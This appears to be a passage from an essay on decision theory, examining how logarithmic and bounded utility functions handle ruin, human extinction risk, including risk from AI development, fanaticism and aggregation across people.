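The growth argument looks stronger when the possible loss is total, because a player who reaches zero cannot bet again. Peters rejects any gamble with a chance of bankruptcy, and says that a player who stays even slightly above zero will recover over time if good bets remain available.

This means the logarithm of a loss measures how long it takes to recover. A Kelly bettor with the 75% coin typically needs about 106 rounds to recover from losing 99.9999% of their wealth, and about 1,760 rounds if they have only 10^−100 of their original wealth left. They can never recover from losing everything, so it makes sense to treat exact zero as a different kind of loss when there are endless rounds ahead.

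People don't have endless rounds. With 100 tosses left, the bettor who lost 99.9999% will typically end with about half of their original wealth. With ten left, they will end with almost nothing, much like someone who lost everything. The logarithmic rule treats losing 99.9999% as finitely bad and losing everything as infinitely bad, however many tosses remain, but the growth argument supports a large difference between them only when there is time to recover.

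The argument also doesn't support infinite aversion to a one-time risk. Suppose a bettor can double their wealth by accepting a one in a trillion chance of losing everything. If they accept and then bet the same fractions of their wealth as they would have otherwise, they will almost certainly be twice as rich at every later date as if they had refused. Kelly recommended his strategy because it gets ahead and stays ahead. Accepting the risk does the same here with a probability of 99.9999999999%, but the logarithmic rule forbids it.

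If the bettor accepts the same risk in every round, ruin is certain eventually, but at one round a second it would take about 32,000 years on average. Staking everything on our coin carries a 25% risk per round, which will probably ruin the bettor within three rounds.

Bettors who lose all their money may still be able to bet again using future earnings. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* calculates that if future earnings add 20% to a bettor's wealth, they should stake 60% of their present money on the 75% coin instead of half. If future earnings exceed present wealth, they should stake all their present money.

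The growth argument does support avoiding substantial or repeated risks of ruin while good bets remain. How much caution that requires depends on how many bets remain, how good they are and whether the bettor could start again. On the last bet, there is no future growth to protect, so someone who refuses to stake everything needs another reason.

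## What does the rule say about risking human extinction?

If a gamble ended in human extinction, nobody would be left to recover from the loss or make another bet. In a 2022 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried, who had just said that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, was willing to play as long as people would not have settled the second Earth anyway.

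An expected-value maximiser accepts Cowen's offer, because a 51% chance of two Earths is worth 1.02 Earths, and accepts again each time he repeats it. After ten rounds there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing is left. Cowen asked whether this amounted to gambling oneself into nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence instead. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quotes the judge at Bankman-Fried's sentencing, who called him a man willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth continues.

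If extinction is a zero outcome, a logarithmic planner refuses Cowen's game. The refusal seems right, but it is weak evidence for the logarithm, because almost any risk aversion produces it. A planner with CRRA utility refuses if γ is above about 0.03. The logarithm differs from milder risk aversion only when the odds are much better. A planner with square-root utility would play if the chance of success were above 71%, while the logarithmic planner would refuse at 99.9999%, even if the prize were a trillion Earths.

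Harwood offers a case in which the rule is less obviously right. Only 1,000 people are left. They can take a 51% chance that all of them survive and a 49% chance that all of them die, or guarantee that 500 people, chosen at random, survive. The gamble saves 510 people on average and gives each person a 51% chance of living instead of 50%, so everyone would vote for it if they cared only about themselves. Under the logarithmic rule, they should guarantee the 500 survivors. Harwood doesn't think this is clearly wrong, and many people would probably give up one percentage point of their own chance of survival to ensure that humanity continued.

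But the rule would still reject the gamble if it had a 99.9% chance of saving all 1,000 people and the alternative saved only one. Each person would then face a 99.9% chance of death instead of 0.1%, and humanity would still end when the lone survivor died. Anyone who likes the rule's first answer because it protects the species should reject its second. For that purpose, the rule's zero point should not be a headcount of zero, because a population can be too small to recover long before everyone is dead.

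### Never betting everything

The blogger Scott Alexander used Kelly betting to argue for treating AI differently from other technologies. He was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI to the activists who fought nuclear power and, in Aaronson's view, made the world more dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed about nuclear power. He argued that science and technology are very good bets on the whole, and that society can absorb occasional losses such as leaded gasoline. But a Kelly bettor never stakes everything, however good the bet, as society would by building a technology that could destroy the world.

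He illustrated this with ten technologies that each have an even chance of going well. If they are like nuclear power, the failures kill some people and everyone else ends up safe and rich. If each failure kills everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. (The even odds are part of the illustration, not an estimate of the danger from AI.)

The comparison with Kelly betting only partly holds. In Cowen's game, a Kelly bettor who could choose the stake would risk 2% of what they had, but Cowen allows only 0% or 100%, so they would refuse. However, the theorem behind the formula concerns long sequences of bets, so it doesn't establish how bad it would be to lose the last one. Alexander doesn't follow the formula strictly either. He says that the first vaccination had some minuscule chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he doesn't think people should have refused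 it. He also thinks a world that never tried to build AI would be depressing. He thinks we should be much more careful with such risks, which is compatible with a large but finite aversion to extinction.

One objection is that AI development consists of many separate projects, so developers can start small, see how each system turns out, and expand or slow down accordingly, as a Kelly bettor adjusts the stake. This is a good reply if dangerous systems give some warning while the damage is still limited. But Alexander worries about an AI that appears to work well until it can do enormous harm, and small early projects would reveal little about that danger.

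Another objection is that refusing a technology can also risk extinction, because AI might help prevent a different catastrophe. Someone who puts the danger from AI at one in a million and the danger from nuclear war at 10% has little reason to base the decision on the first danger alone. Another country or company might also build the technology anyway. In both cases the planner has to compare two risks of extinction, and the advice never to bet everything doesn't help with that.

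### No option is free of risk

Doing nothing carries some risk too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, though presumably not zero. If extinction is a zero outcome, the strict rule therefore ranks all available policies equally and no longer gives the planner a reason to turn down Cowen's game.

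The lexical rule avoids the ties, but a planner who followed it would keep the whole world in poverty for a thousand years to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.

The planner also needs to decide which years count. If the aim is to avoid extinction at any time in the future, the probability of extinction may be 1 whatever anyone does, and all the options tie again. If the aim is to avoid it in the next century, the planner will accept any amount of danger in the century after that. On a hundred-year horizon, the rule forbids a project that makes this century slightly more dangerous and all later ones much safer, but it might require the same project on a thousand-year horizon.

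### Extinction as a finite loss

The rule gives more usable advice if some value remains after extinction. For example, a planner might count everyone who ever lives, including the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived. If the planner expects another 10^20 people, extinction now would reduce the total to about one billionth of what it would otherwise be.

Let φ be the fraction of present value that remains after extinction. A gamble multiplies present value by G with probability 1 − p and ends in extinction with probability p. The logarithmic planner accepts if

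(1 − p) ln G + p ln φ > 0

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) < ln G / ln(1/φ)

With φ = one billionth and G = 10, the right-hand side is 1/9, so the planner accepts any risk of extinction below 10%. The table shows the limit for other values.

| Gain if humanity survives | φ = 1/1,000 | φ = one billionth | φ = 10^−100 | Expected-value maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9% | 3% | 0.3% | 50% |
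| 10-fold | 25% | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| Billion-fold | 75% | 50% | 8% | 99.9999999% |
| 10^100-fold | 97% | 92% | 50% | almost 100% |

The planner still refuses Cowen's game. They would accept a 49% risk for a doubling only if they thought "extinction" preserved almost half of present value. But they would accept a 10% risk of killing everyone for a tenfold improvement, whereas the rule rejects any risk of extinction when φ is exactly zero.

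Choosing a smaller φ restores caution slowly. Cutting it from one billionth to 10^−100 lowers the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for a tenfold gain only from 10% to 1%. The planner would turn down a one in a million risk for that gain only if φ were below about 10^−999,999. Any plausible estimate of what remains after extinction would be either zero or larger than that.

The logarithmic planner also does badly when gambles are repeated. Suppose extinction always leaves one billionth of *today's* value, and the planner is offered a series of tenfold gains, each at the highest risk they will accept. The first risk is 1 in 10. After a win there is more to lose, so the second is 1 in 11, the third 1 in 12, and so on. The chance of surviving n gambles is 9/(9 + n), which is one half after nine gambles and one tenth after 81. It tends to zero, so extinction eventually becomes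 almost certain, as it does under Bankman-Fried's approach, but more slowly. A planner with utility −1/x would accept a risk of about one in a billion at first and a tenth as much each time after that, so their total risk over an endless series would stay at about one in a billion.

### Jones's model of AI and extinction

Economists usually make extinction finite in a different way. They set the utility of being dead at zero and the utility of a year of life at

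u(c) = ū + ln c

where c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes ordinary life better than death. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this function to ask how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for the economic growth that AI might bring.

The constant ū comes from the value of a statistical life. In the United States that is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If we measure consumption in multiples of today's American average, ln c is zero now and ū is 6.

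In the simplest version, people use advanced AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g during that time, and each year carries a risk δ of extinction. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

One more year raises consumption c by the fraction g but has probability δ of killing every survivor. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption at the level then reached. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c years of consumption.

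Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1%, and calls the risk figures made up. With these numbers, the planner continues until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so ln c has to rise by 4.

| Risk aversion | Consumption at the best stopping point | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
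| γ = 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones chooses ū separately for each γ so that all three planners put the same value on a year of life at today's consumption. They differ in how fast that value rises as people get richer. With γ = 2 it rises linearly with consumption, and a 57% increase in consumption raises it from 6 to 10 years' worth of consumption. With the logarithm, adding just one year's worth requires multiplying consumption by 2.7. Under the logarithmic rule, people who are already rich therefore still find more growth worth a sizeable chance of death.

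The logarithmic planner's choice is also very sensitive to the annual risk, δ. Raising δ from 1% to 2% lowers g/δ to 5, which is less than 6, so a planner who would have accepted a one in three chance of extinction shouldn't use the AI at all.

Jones points out that rich and poor people would also disagree. Suppose a planner for people who consume a fiftieth of the American average faces the 2% risk that made the American planner stop immediately. At that level of consumption, a year of life is worth only about two years' consumption, so this planner would use the AI for 29 years and accept a 44% chance of extinction.

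The finite-loss formula helps explain these large numbers. Adding 6 to ln c gives zero when c is e^−6, or about 1/400. In Jones's model, being dead is therefore as good as living on about $100 a year, and the planner treats extinction as a fall to that level. This is the same kind of floor as Weitzman's, but he used about 100 where Jones uses 6. With φ = 1/400, the planner would accept up to a 28% risk of extinction for a tenfold gain. With Weitzman's figure, the limit would be about 2%.

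This model still has an infinite aversion to zero, but it applies to people being alive and consuming nothing rather than to extinction. Everyone living on a dollar a year is worse than extinction, and the planner would choose certain extinction over any chance of survival with zero consumption. Someone drawn to the logarithmic rule because it forbids gambling with humanity's existence gets the opposite priority from the standard economic version.

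#### Infinite growth, longer lives and patience

Jones also considers a single, immediate risk instead of an annual one. If humanity survives, either growth rises from 2% to 10% a year or a "singularity" makes consumption infinite at once. The table shows the largest risk each planner would accept. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate from other causes, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

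| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 1 exactly, the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption. This is the infinity obsession described earlier, applied to human extinction. Jones finds the result unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes γ above 1. The logarithmic planner would also take extreme risks for a finite gain, accepting a 99% chance of extinction if the other 1% multiplied consumption by about 10^258.

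Even the cautious planners take large risks when the gain is longer lives, because extra years of life don't have diminishing returns the way extra consumption does. This result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject that assumption.

Caring more about the future makes a planner with γ = 2 accept less extinction risk, but it makes a planner with logarithmic utility accept more. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3% when Jones lowers the discount rate without lengthening lives, and it approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. We might expect this, since extinction destroys a longer future. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk for raising growth from 2% to 10% is 36% at an effective discount rate of 2% a year and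 50% at a rate of 1%, and it approaches 80% as the rate falls to zero. Logarithmic utility never levels off as the economy grows, and it rises five times as fast at 10% growth as at 2%. A sufficiently patient planner cares about little besides this difference, and so would accept about a one in five chance of survival in exchange for the faster growth.

The answer therefore depends heavily on whether γ is above 1, which the evidence does not settle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers values from 0.7 to 2, which it takes to comfortably include reasonable estimates, and finds that the gains from AI are much more likely to outweigh extinction when γ is 1 or less. Levy's argument that γ must be close to 1 was about gambles over personal wealth, and people may well want a more cautious rule for gambles with everyone's lives.

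Jones sounds much more worried about extinction in his later work. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

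The two results are compatible. A logarithmic planner with ū = 6 would permanently give up about 6% of consumption to remove a 1% risk of extinction, but would also accept a one in three risk for a 55-fold increase in consumption. Any planner who accepts the usual value of a statistical life will pay a lot for safety at today's income, and the choice of the logarithm matters when the potential gains are enormous.

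### Is standing still safe?

Jones compares using AI with a world that carries on safely without it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether such a world is available. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing, the risk stays at its current level forever, and a constant risk above zero eventually leads to catastrophe. Returning to the technology of 1924 would remove many present dangers, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

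In this model, faster progress can't reduce the chance of long-term survival. If the risk falls towards zero quickly enough as technology advances, faster progress shortens the dangerous stages. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The argument assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. It doesn't apply to risks that come from the act of inventing something, because stopping avoids the risk from all later inventions. Alexander's ten technologies carry this kind of risk, and the one-time risk in Jones's second model is another example.

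Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the risk might fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they are willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety. The risk can then rise at first and fall later. They represent this with a planner who keeps a share x of the consumption that technology A makes possible and gives up the rest for safety. The annual risk is

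δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are positive constants and β is greater than both α and 1. More technology raises the risk, and giving up consumption lowers it. They find that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely if the utility function is concave enough.

A logarithmic planner reduces the annual risk slightly too slowly to keep catastrophe from becoming certain. The planner's best policy keeps that risk inversely proportional to the value of the future. This value grows with ln c, which rises roughly in proportion to time when the economy grows steadily. So the risk falls like 1/t, where t is the number of years that have passed. Risks that fall this slowly add up without limit, so catastrophe eventually happens, as it did for the planner who kept accepting tenfold gains. With γ = 2, the risk falls exponentially and its total is finite.

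The planner accepts a policy that is certain to end in extinction, even though a somewhat more cautious one would give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely. This result depends on the planner discounting the future. It is also less bad than it sounds, because extinction can take a very long time to happen when the risk falls like 1/t.

The lexical planner, who cares first about avoiding extinction, would choose the rate of progress that minimises total risk. In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Infinite aversion to extinction therefore doesn't automatically favour halting technological progress. Whether it favours halting a particular technology, such as advanced AI, depends on how much of the risk comes from developing it.

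### When survival could be worse

In the cases discussed so far, extinction has been the worst possible outcome, apart from extreme poverty in Jones's model. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers futures worse than extinction. Longtermists hold that our most urgent priority is to ensure a long and good future for humanity. Pettigrew argues that if they are also averse to risk, they might have to recommend making extinction more likely.

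He imagines a donor choosing between a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount. The four possible futures are valued in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for the risk-averse donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
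| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The Happy Future Fund has a much higher expected value, because the long happy future is a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one. Pettigrew's donor instead uses Buchak's risk-weighted theory, and raises the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome to the power of 1.5. This makes the donor moderately cautious, valuing an even chance of 100 units at about 35. As the last column shows, the miserable future now gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, so humanity's survival has a negative value overall and the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

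The result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. If the latter probability were ten times lower, the same donor would support the Happy Future Fund, although a more risk-averse donor might not.

A logarithmic donor can't use Pettigrew's values as they stand, because one of them is negative. Suppose the donor shifts the scale so that the long miserable future has value zero. That future then becomes infinitely bad, and under the lexical rule the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation however unlikely misery is, since extinction rules it out. If zero is set even slightly lower, extinction is worth about half as much as the long happy future, and the advice reverses unless the miserable future is worth less than about 10^−30 of what extinction is worth. A donor with infinite aversion to zero may therefore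 have to prevent extinction above all else or bring it about, depending on which outcome is assigned zero.

Pettigrew's second argument is meant to apply to people who are not risk averse themselves. He thinks the leader of a group of roped climbers should turn back if some of the others would rather do so than risk serious injury. He concludes that anyone making a decision that could harm many people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor might have to support the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject the longtermist's view of value, but he remains agnostic.

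Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the climbing case shows only that we shouldn't expose people to serious risks without their consent. They also doubt that we can defer to future people's attitudes to risk when our choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a couple can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later who is certain to be merely satisfied. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold. If the couple have the cautious child, that child's attitude favours having waited, and if they wait, the bold child's attitude favours the gamble, so deferring to the child's attitude counts against whichever choice they make. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues more generally that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both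 respects them and works when different choices create different people.

Despite these replies, the first argument still applies to donors who are themselves risk averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer it on practical grounds. Someone who fears a long, miserable future could work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, which would improve humanity's prospects instead of ending them. Extinction is also very unlikely to happen quietly. A voluntary end to having children would require everyone to take part, and more realistic methods, such as war or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in the kind of world the donor wants to prevent.

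This seems a strong reply to anyone choosing between real interventions, and it applies equally to a lexical donor who sets zero at the miserable future. Such a donor should support whichever intervention most reduces the chance of that future, and the Quiet End Foundation would probably do badly by that measure. But the donor's decision would depend entirely on these practical estimates. If two interventions reduced the chance of misery by nearly the same amount and one of them also ended humanity, the donor would still choose that one if it reduced the chance by just one in a trillion more.

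## Can the rule be repaired at both ends?

The logarithm sets no limit on how bad or how good an outcome can be. The donor would end humanity over a one in a trillion difference because the donor's rule has no lower limit, while the agent pays the mugger because of a missing upper limit. Repairing the rule at one end usually leaves the other end unchanged.

### A floor under losses

The simplest repair for the lower end replaces ln x with ln(b + x), where b is a small positive amount. Utility at x = 0 is then ln b, which is finite. If the agent has reserves that x leaves out, such as future earnings, adding b just counts them. Otherwise, the choice of b is a judgement about how bad it is to have nothing. The agent will then accept a small enough chance of total loss in return for a gain, as it would if extinction left some value behind.

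The floor also removes the infinite value of a sure unit of future consumption in Weitzman's dismal theorem, because marginal utility can't rise above 1/b. If b is a thousandth of today's consumption, an agent who cares equally about the present and the future will give up at most 1,001 units of consumption now per sure unit later.

But utility still has no upper limit, so the agent is still fanatical. Muggings get slightly worse, because an agent with ln x always keeps some fraction of its wealth, whereas with the floor it will hand over everything for a one in a million chance of a prize whose value has about three million digits.

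Millner proposes a wider family, *harmonic absolute risk aversion* functions, which are common in finance. For γ above 1 they have the form

U(c) = −(ν + c/γ)^(1−γ)

where c is consumption and ν is a positive constant. At γ = 1 the family gives ln(ν + c), the logarithm with a floor. When γ is above 1, utility is finite at zero and also has an upper limit, so these functions repair both ends, though they are no longer logarithmic in between.

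Weitzman objected that bounding utility only replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large number. Millner answers with an example in which γ is 4 and log consumption has a very fat tail. Raising ν from 0.001 to 1, where 1 is today's consumption, cuts the price of a sure unit by a factor of about 10^8, but above 1 the choice of ν hardly matters. However, relative risk aversion in this family is c/(ν + c/γ), which falls to zero as consumption falls to zero. With ν = 1 it is only 0.8 at today's consumption, less than the logarithm's. The price is stable because the agent cares less about proportional losses as it gets poorer, which is odd if the agent is worried about destitution.

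### A cap on gains

A cap fixes the upper end. One function that has both a floor and a cap is

u(x) = ln(b + x) − ln(M + x)

where M is much larger than b. For outcomes well above b and well below M, this is almost exactly ln x minus a constant. It levels off above M and stops at ln(b/M) when x is zero. Setting b to zero leaves a cap without a floor, and dropping the second term leaves a floor without a cap. The table assumes that b is a thousandth of the agent's present wealth and M is a trillion times that wealth.

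| Utility | Highest chance of total loss accepted for a doubling | Most paid for a one in a million chance of any prize, however large |
|---|---|---|
| ln x | none | any share short of everything |
| Floor only | 9% | everything |
| Cap only | none | 0.0028% of wealth |
| Floor and cap | 9% | 0.0028% of wealth |

The cap also stops the swaps that led the plain logarithmic agent to near-certain death. Each swap the devil offered raised the logarithm of the lifespan by 1%. If M is a trillion years, the agent stops after about 258 swaps, when the ticket still has a 77% chance of working.

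Millner cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky that describes a further advantage of bounding utility at both ends. If one policy is better than another, changing what happens in sufficiently unlikely events can't reverse the ranking. Suppose the policies differ by d in expected utility, and the utility scale has length R. Changing the outcomes of both policies in events with total probability q moves the difference by at most 2qR, so it can't reverse the ranking if q is below d/(2R). In the table's last row, R is 34.5. If two options differ by as much as a sure 1% of wealth, the agent can ignore any event less likely than about 1 in 7,000.

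Millner concludes that bounded utility removes the problem the dismal theorem poses for choosing policies. That goes a little too far, because the safe probability shrinks as the policies get closer in value or the bounds get further apart.

### Giving small probabilities less weight

Another approach keeps the logarithm and changes the probabilities. Buchak's risk-weighted theory does this but doesn't prevent fanaticism. In the formula Beckstead and Thomas give, a chance p of winning y is worth r(p)·u(y) if losing has a utility of zero. The function r adjusts the probability but never reduces it to zero, so the product still grows without limit if u does. The theory doesn't repair the lower end either. If the worst outcome is zero, with probability q, it gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − q). If r squares probabilities, that weight is about 2q when q is small, and multiplying it by the logarithm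 of zero still gives minus infinity.

The extremes disappear only if the weight falls to zero, or nearly zero, while the probability is still positive. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes two recent defences. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, while Nicholas Smith argues that rationality permits this but doesn't require it.

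The simplest version ignores every outcome below a probability threshold. But any outcome can be divided into many less likely ones. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so an agent who described the outcomes finely enough would ignore the whole offer.

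Beckstead and Thomas therefore construct a better version, *tail discounting*. A payoff is in the lower tail if the chance of getting it or a worse one is below the threshold, and in the upper tail if the chance of getting it or a better one is below the threshold. The agent ranks options by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. Splitting outcomes more finely now makes almost no difference.

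A logarithmic agent could average ln x in the same way. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, it would refuse to pay a mugger for a one in a million chance of a vast prize, and it would ignore a one in a million threat to take everything it had. But both problems return above the threshold. The agent would ignore a 1 in 110,000 chance of zero but treat a 1 in 90,000 chance as infinitely bad, and it would still be fanatical about vast prizes with a probability of 1 in 90,000.

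In Beckstead and Thomas's example, the agent compares creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold to creating one life with a probability just above it. The agent doesn't think the first is better, even if the probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

Tail discounting also ignores small but real risks of ruin. Suppose someone saves a few minutes each day by taking a shortcut that has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing them. The risk of each trip falls below the threshold, so the rule ignores it, but over 40 years the trips add up to a 7% chance of death. They could avoid this by evaluating all the trips as one decision, but then the verdict depends on how they group their choices. A government that assessed extinction risks one year at a time would ignore natural ones altogether, since the estimate Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite is far below the threshold.

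Kosonen's chief worry is a money pump. Suppose you will receive $100 if a coin lands heads, and you may then swap the $100 for a 1 in 90,000 chance of a vast prize. You know that you would swap, because that chance is above the threshold. But before the toss, your chance of getting the prize is 1 in 180,000, which is below the threshold, so you ignore it and prefer the even chance of $100. You would therefore pay now to have the later offer withdrawn, even though you could refuse it for free when it came.

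### What a cap costs

An agent with a cap on its utility is timid. To show what is wrong with this, Beckstead and Thomas start with a mechanism that has a 10% chance of being activated and saves 1,000 lives if it is. A second mechanism, if activated, saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each change multiplies the likely number saved by ten and loses at most one life. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change is an improvement, the last mechanism is better than the first, and an agent is mistaken if it thinks no number of lives would make a 9.9% chance of saving them better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000.

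A logarithmic planner with a high cap would agree that the last mechanism is better than the first, but would reject many of the changes. Suppose b is today's population of eight billion and M is 10^20 lives. The planner then accepts the first 29 changes and refuses the thirtieth, which raises the likely number saved from 10^32 to 10^33 and lowers the number saved after a failure from 971 to 970. The planner gives more weight to a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer life than to a 9.9% chance of saving 9 × 10^32 more.

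Kosonen describes a similar problem at the lower end. If utility can't fall below some limit, and a large number of miserable lives brings the world close to it, then adding many more hardly lowers utility. So it might be worth accepting a gamble with a 50% chance of creating those extra lives and a 50% chance of giving one more person a lollipop. The floor in ln(b + x) avoids this only if outcomes can't be negative.

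The cap also leads the planner to take an unusual kind of long shot. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't rule out that someone falsified the records. Suppose our planner counts past lives and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the records are false. The past contained 10^26 good lives if the records are right and 10^11 if they are false. If they are right, the world is so far above the cap that further benefits count for almost nothing. The planner would therefore rather help one person if the records are false than give the same help to all eight billion people if they are right. Under the logarithmic rule without the cap, helping the eight billion would have thousands of times more expected value.

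The cap doesn't fully stop muggings. Harwood notes that an agent far below its cap can still be mugged, just like one who faces a limit on the prizes themselves. Kosonen adds that a bounded agent won't lose everything in one mugging but might if the mugger keeps coming back. With the cap in the table, the mugger would need about 25,000 visits to extract half the agent's wealth.

A reader's comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a bound low enough to affect practical decisions looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while an agent with an astronomically high bound behaves in practice as if it had none. This is less damaging to a logarithmic agent than to one whose utility is linear below the bound, since even a very high bound on logarithmic utility keeps the payments small.

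#### Doubting the cap

A further problem arises if the agent isn't sure its utility should have a cap. Many philosophers think we should handle uncertainty about values the same way as uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that this makes the cap useless. They also assume that the agent prefers one option to another if every theory it takes seriously ranks the first at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories, so it is unbounded if any of them is.

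Suppose an agent gives uncapped logarithmic utility a weight of one in a million. It will then give up 1% of its wealth for a one in a million chance of multiplying that wealth by a number with about 4.4 billion digits. The floor fails even more easily, because giving any weight to the theory without a floor makes any chance of zero infinitely bad again.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason to reject expected utility as a way of handling moral uncertainty. One alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. That would keep both bounds but ignore every other theory.

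### Adding up many people's interests

Kosonen's main result is that planners who apply a bounded utility function to everyone's total welfare sometimes choose an option that is better for no one and worse for some people. This violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

The plain logarithm already has this fault, as an example modelled on Kosonen's shows. Alice can have a welfare of 100 for certain, or gamble on a fair coin that gives her 210 on heads and 50 on tails. She ranks gambles by the logarithm of her own welfare, and since √(50 × 210) ≈ 102.5, the gamble is better for her. If she were the only person, the planner would agree. But suppose other people will have a total welfare of 1,000 on heads and zero on tails, whatever she chooses. The totals are then 1,210 or 50 if she gambles, and 1,100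 or 100 if she doesn't. The second pair has the larger product, so the planner chooses the certain 100 for Alice, which is worse for her and no better for anyone else.

Kosonen proves that bounding the planner's utility above and below produces such cases whatever attitude individuals take to risk. Within expected utility theory, the only way to satisfy Pareto is to add up individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But if there could be any number of people, that sum is unbounded, and the planner is fanatical again. Giving up the bounds doesn't remove every conflict either. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find that when infinitely many people may exist, Pareto conflicts with the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better. Many theories besides utilitarianism face the same conflict.

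Adding up utilities can also remove a floor on utility. Millner describes a population in which everyone consumes the same amount c but people differ in how averse they are to risk. A person with risk parameter φ has the utility −(v + c)^(−φ), which is finite even at c = 0, so no individual regards zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose v is 0.1, today's consumption is 1, and the share of people with parameter φ is proportional to e^(−φ). If everyone's consumption dropped to 0.2, a person's disutility would grow like 3.3^φ as φ rises, while the number of such people would shrink only like 2.7^(−φ). Average utility would therefore be minus infinity, as it is in this example whenever consumption falls below about 27% of today's level.

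Millner uses the result to warn against inferring society's attitude to catastrophe from how little most individuals, or a small sample of them, would pay to prevent one. A real population is finite, so its total would be too, but the most risk-averse person among eight billion could still outweigh billions of typical people. That person's influence depends heavily on how the planner scales different people's utilities to compare them. If the planner rescaled each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, the average would stay in that range, and the most cautious people would lose their extra influence.

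### What it costs to have no cap

If an agent is fanatical, someone can construct a gamble that the agent prefers to each of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas's construction, which doesn't assume expected utility theory, starts with any prize. The second prize is so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, the third is so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. Fanaticism guarantees that each of these prizes exists. A gamble that offers the second prize with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4 and so on is better than any of the prizes it could give.

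If a logarithmic agent has one unit of wealth and the first prize doubles it, the later prizes must bring its total to just over 4, 256, 1.8 × 10^19 and 1.8 × 10^308. With these prizes, the agent will be disappointed with any result, just as it would be with any prize from Menger's game.

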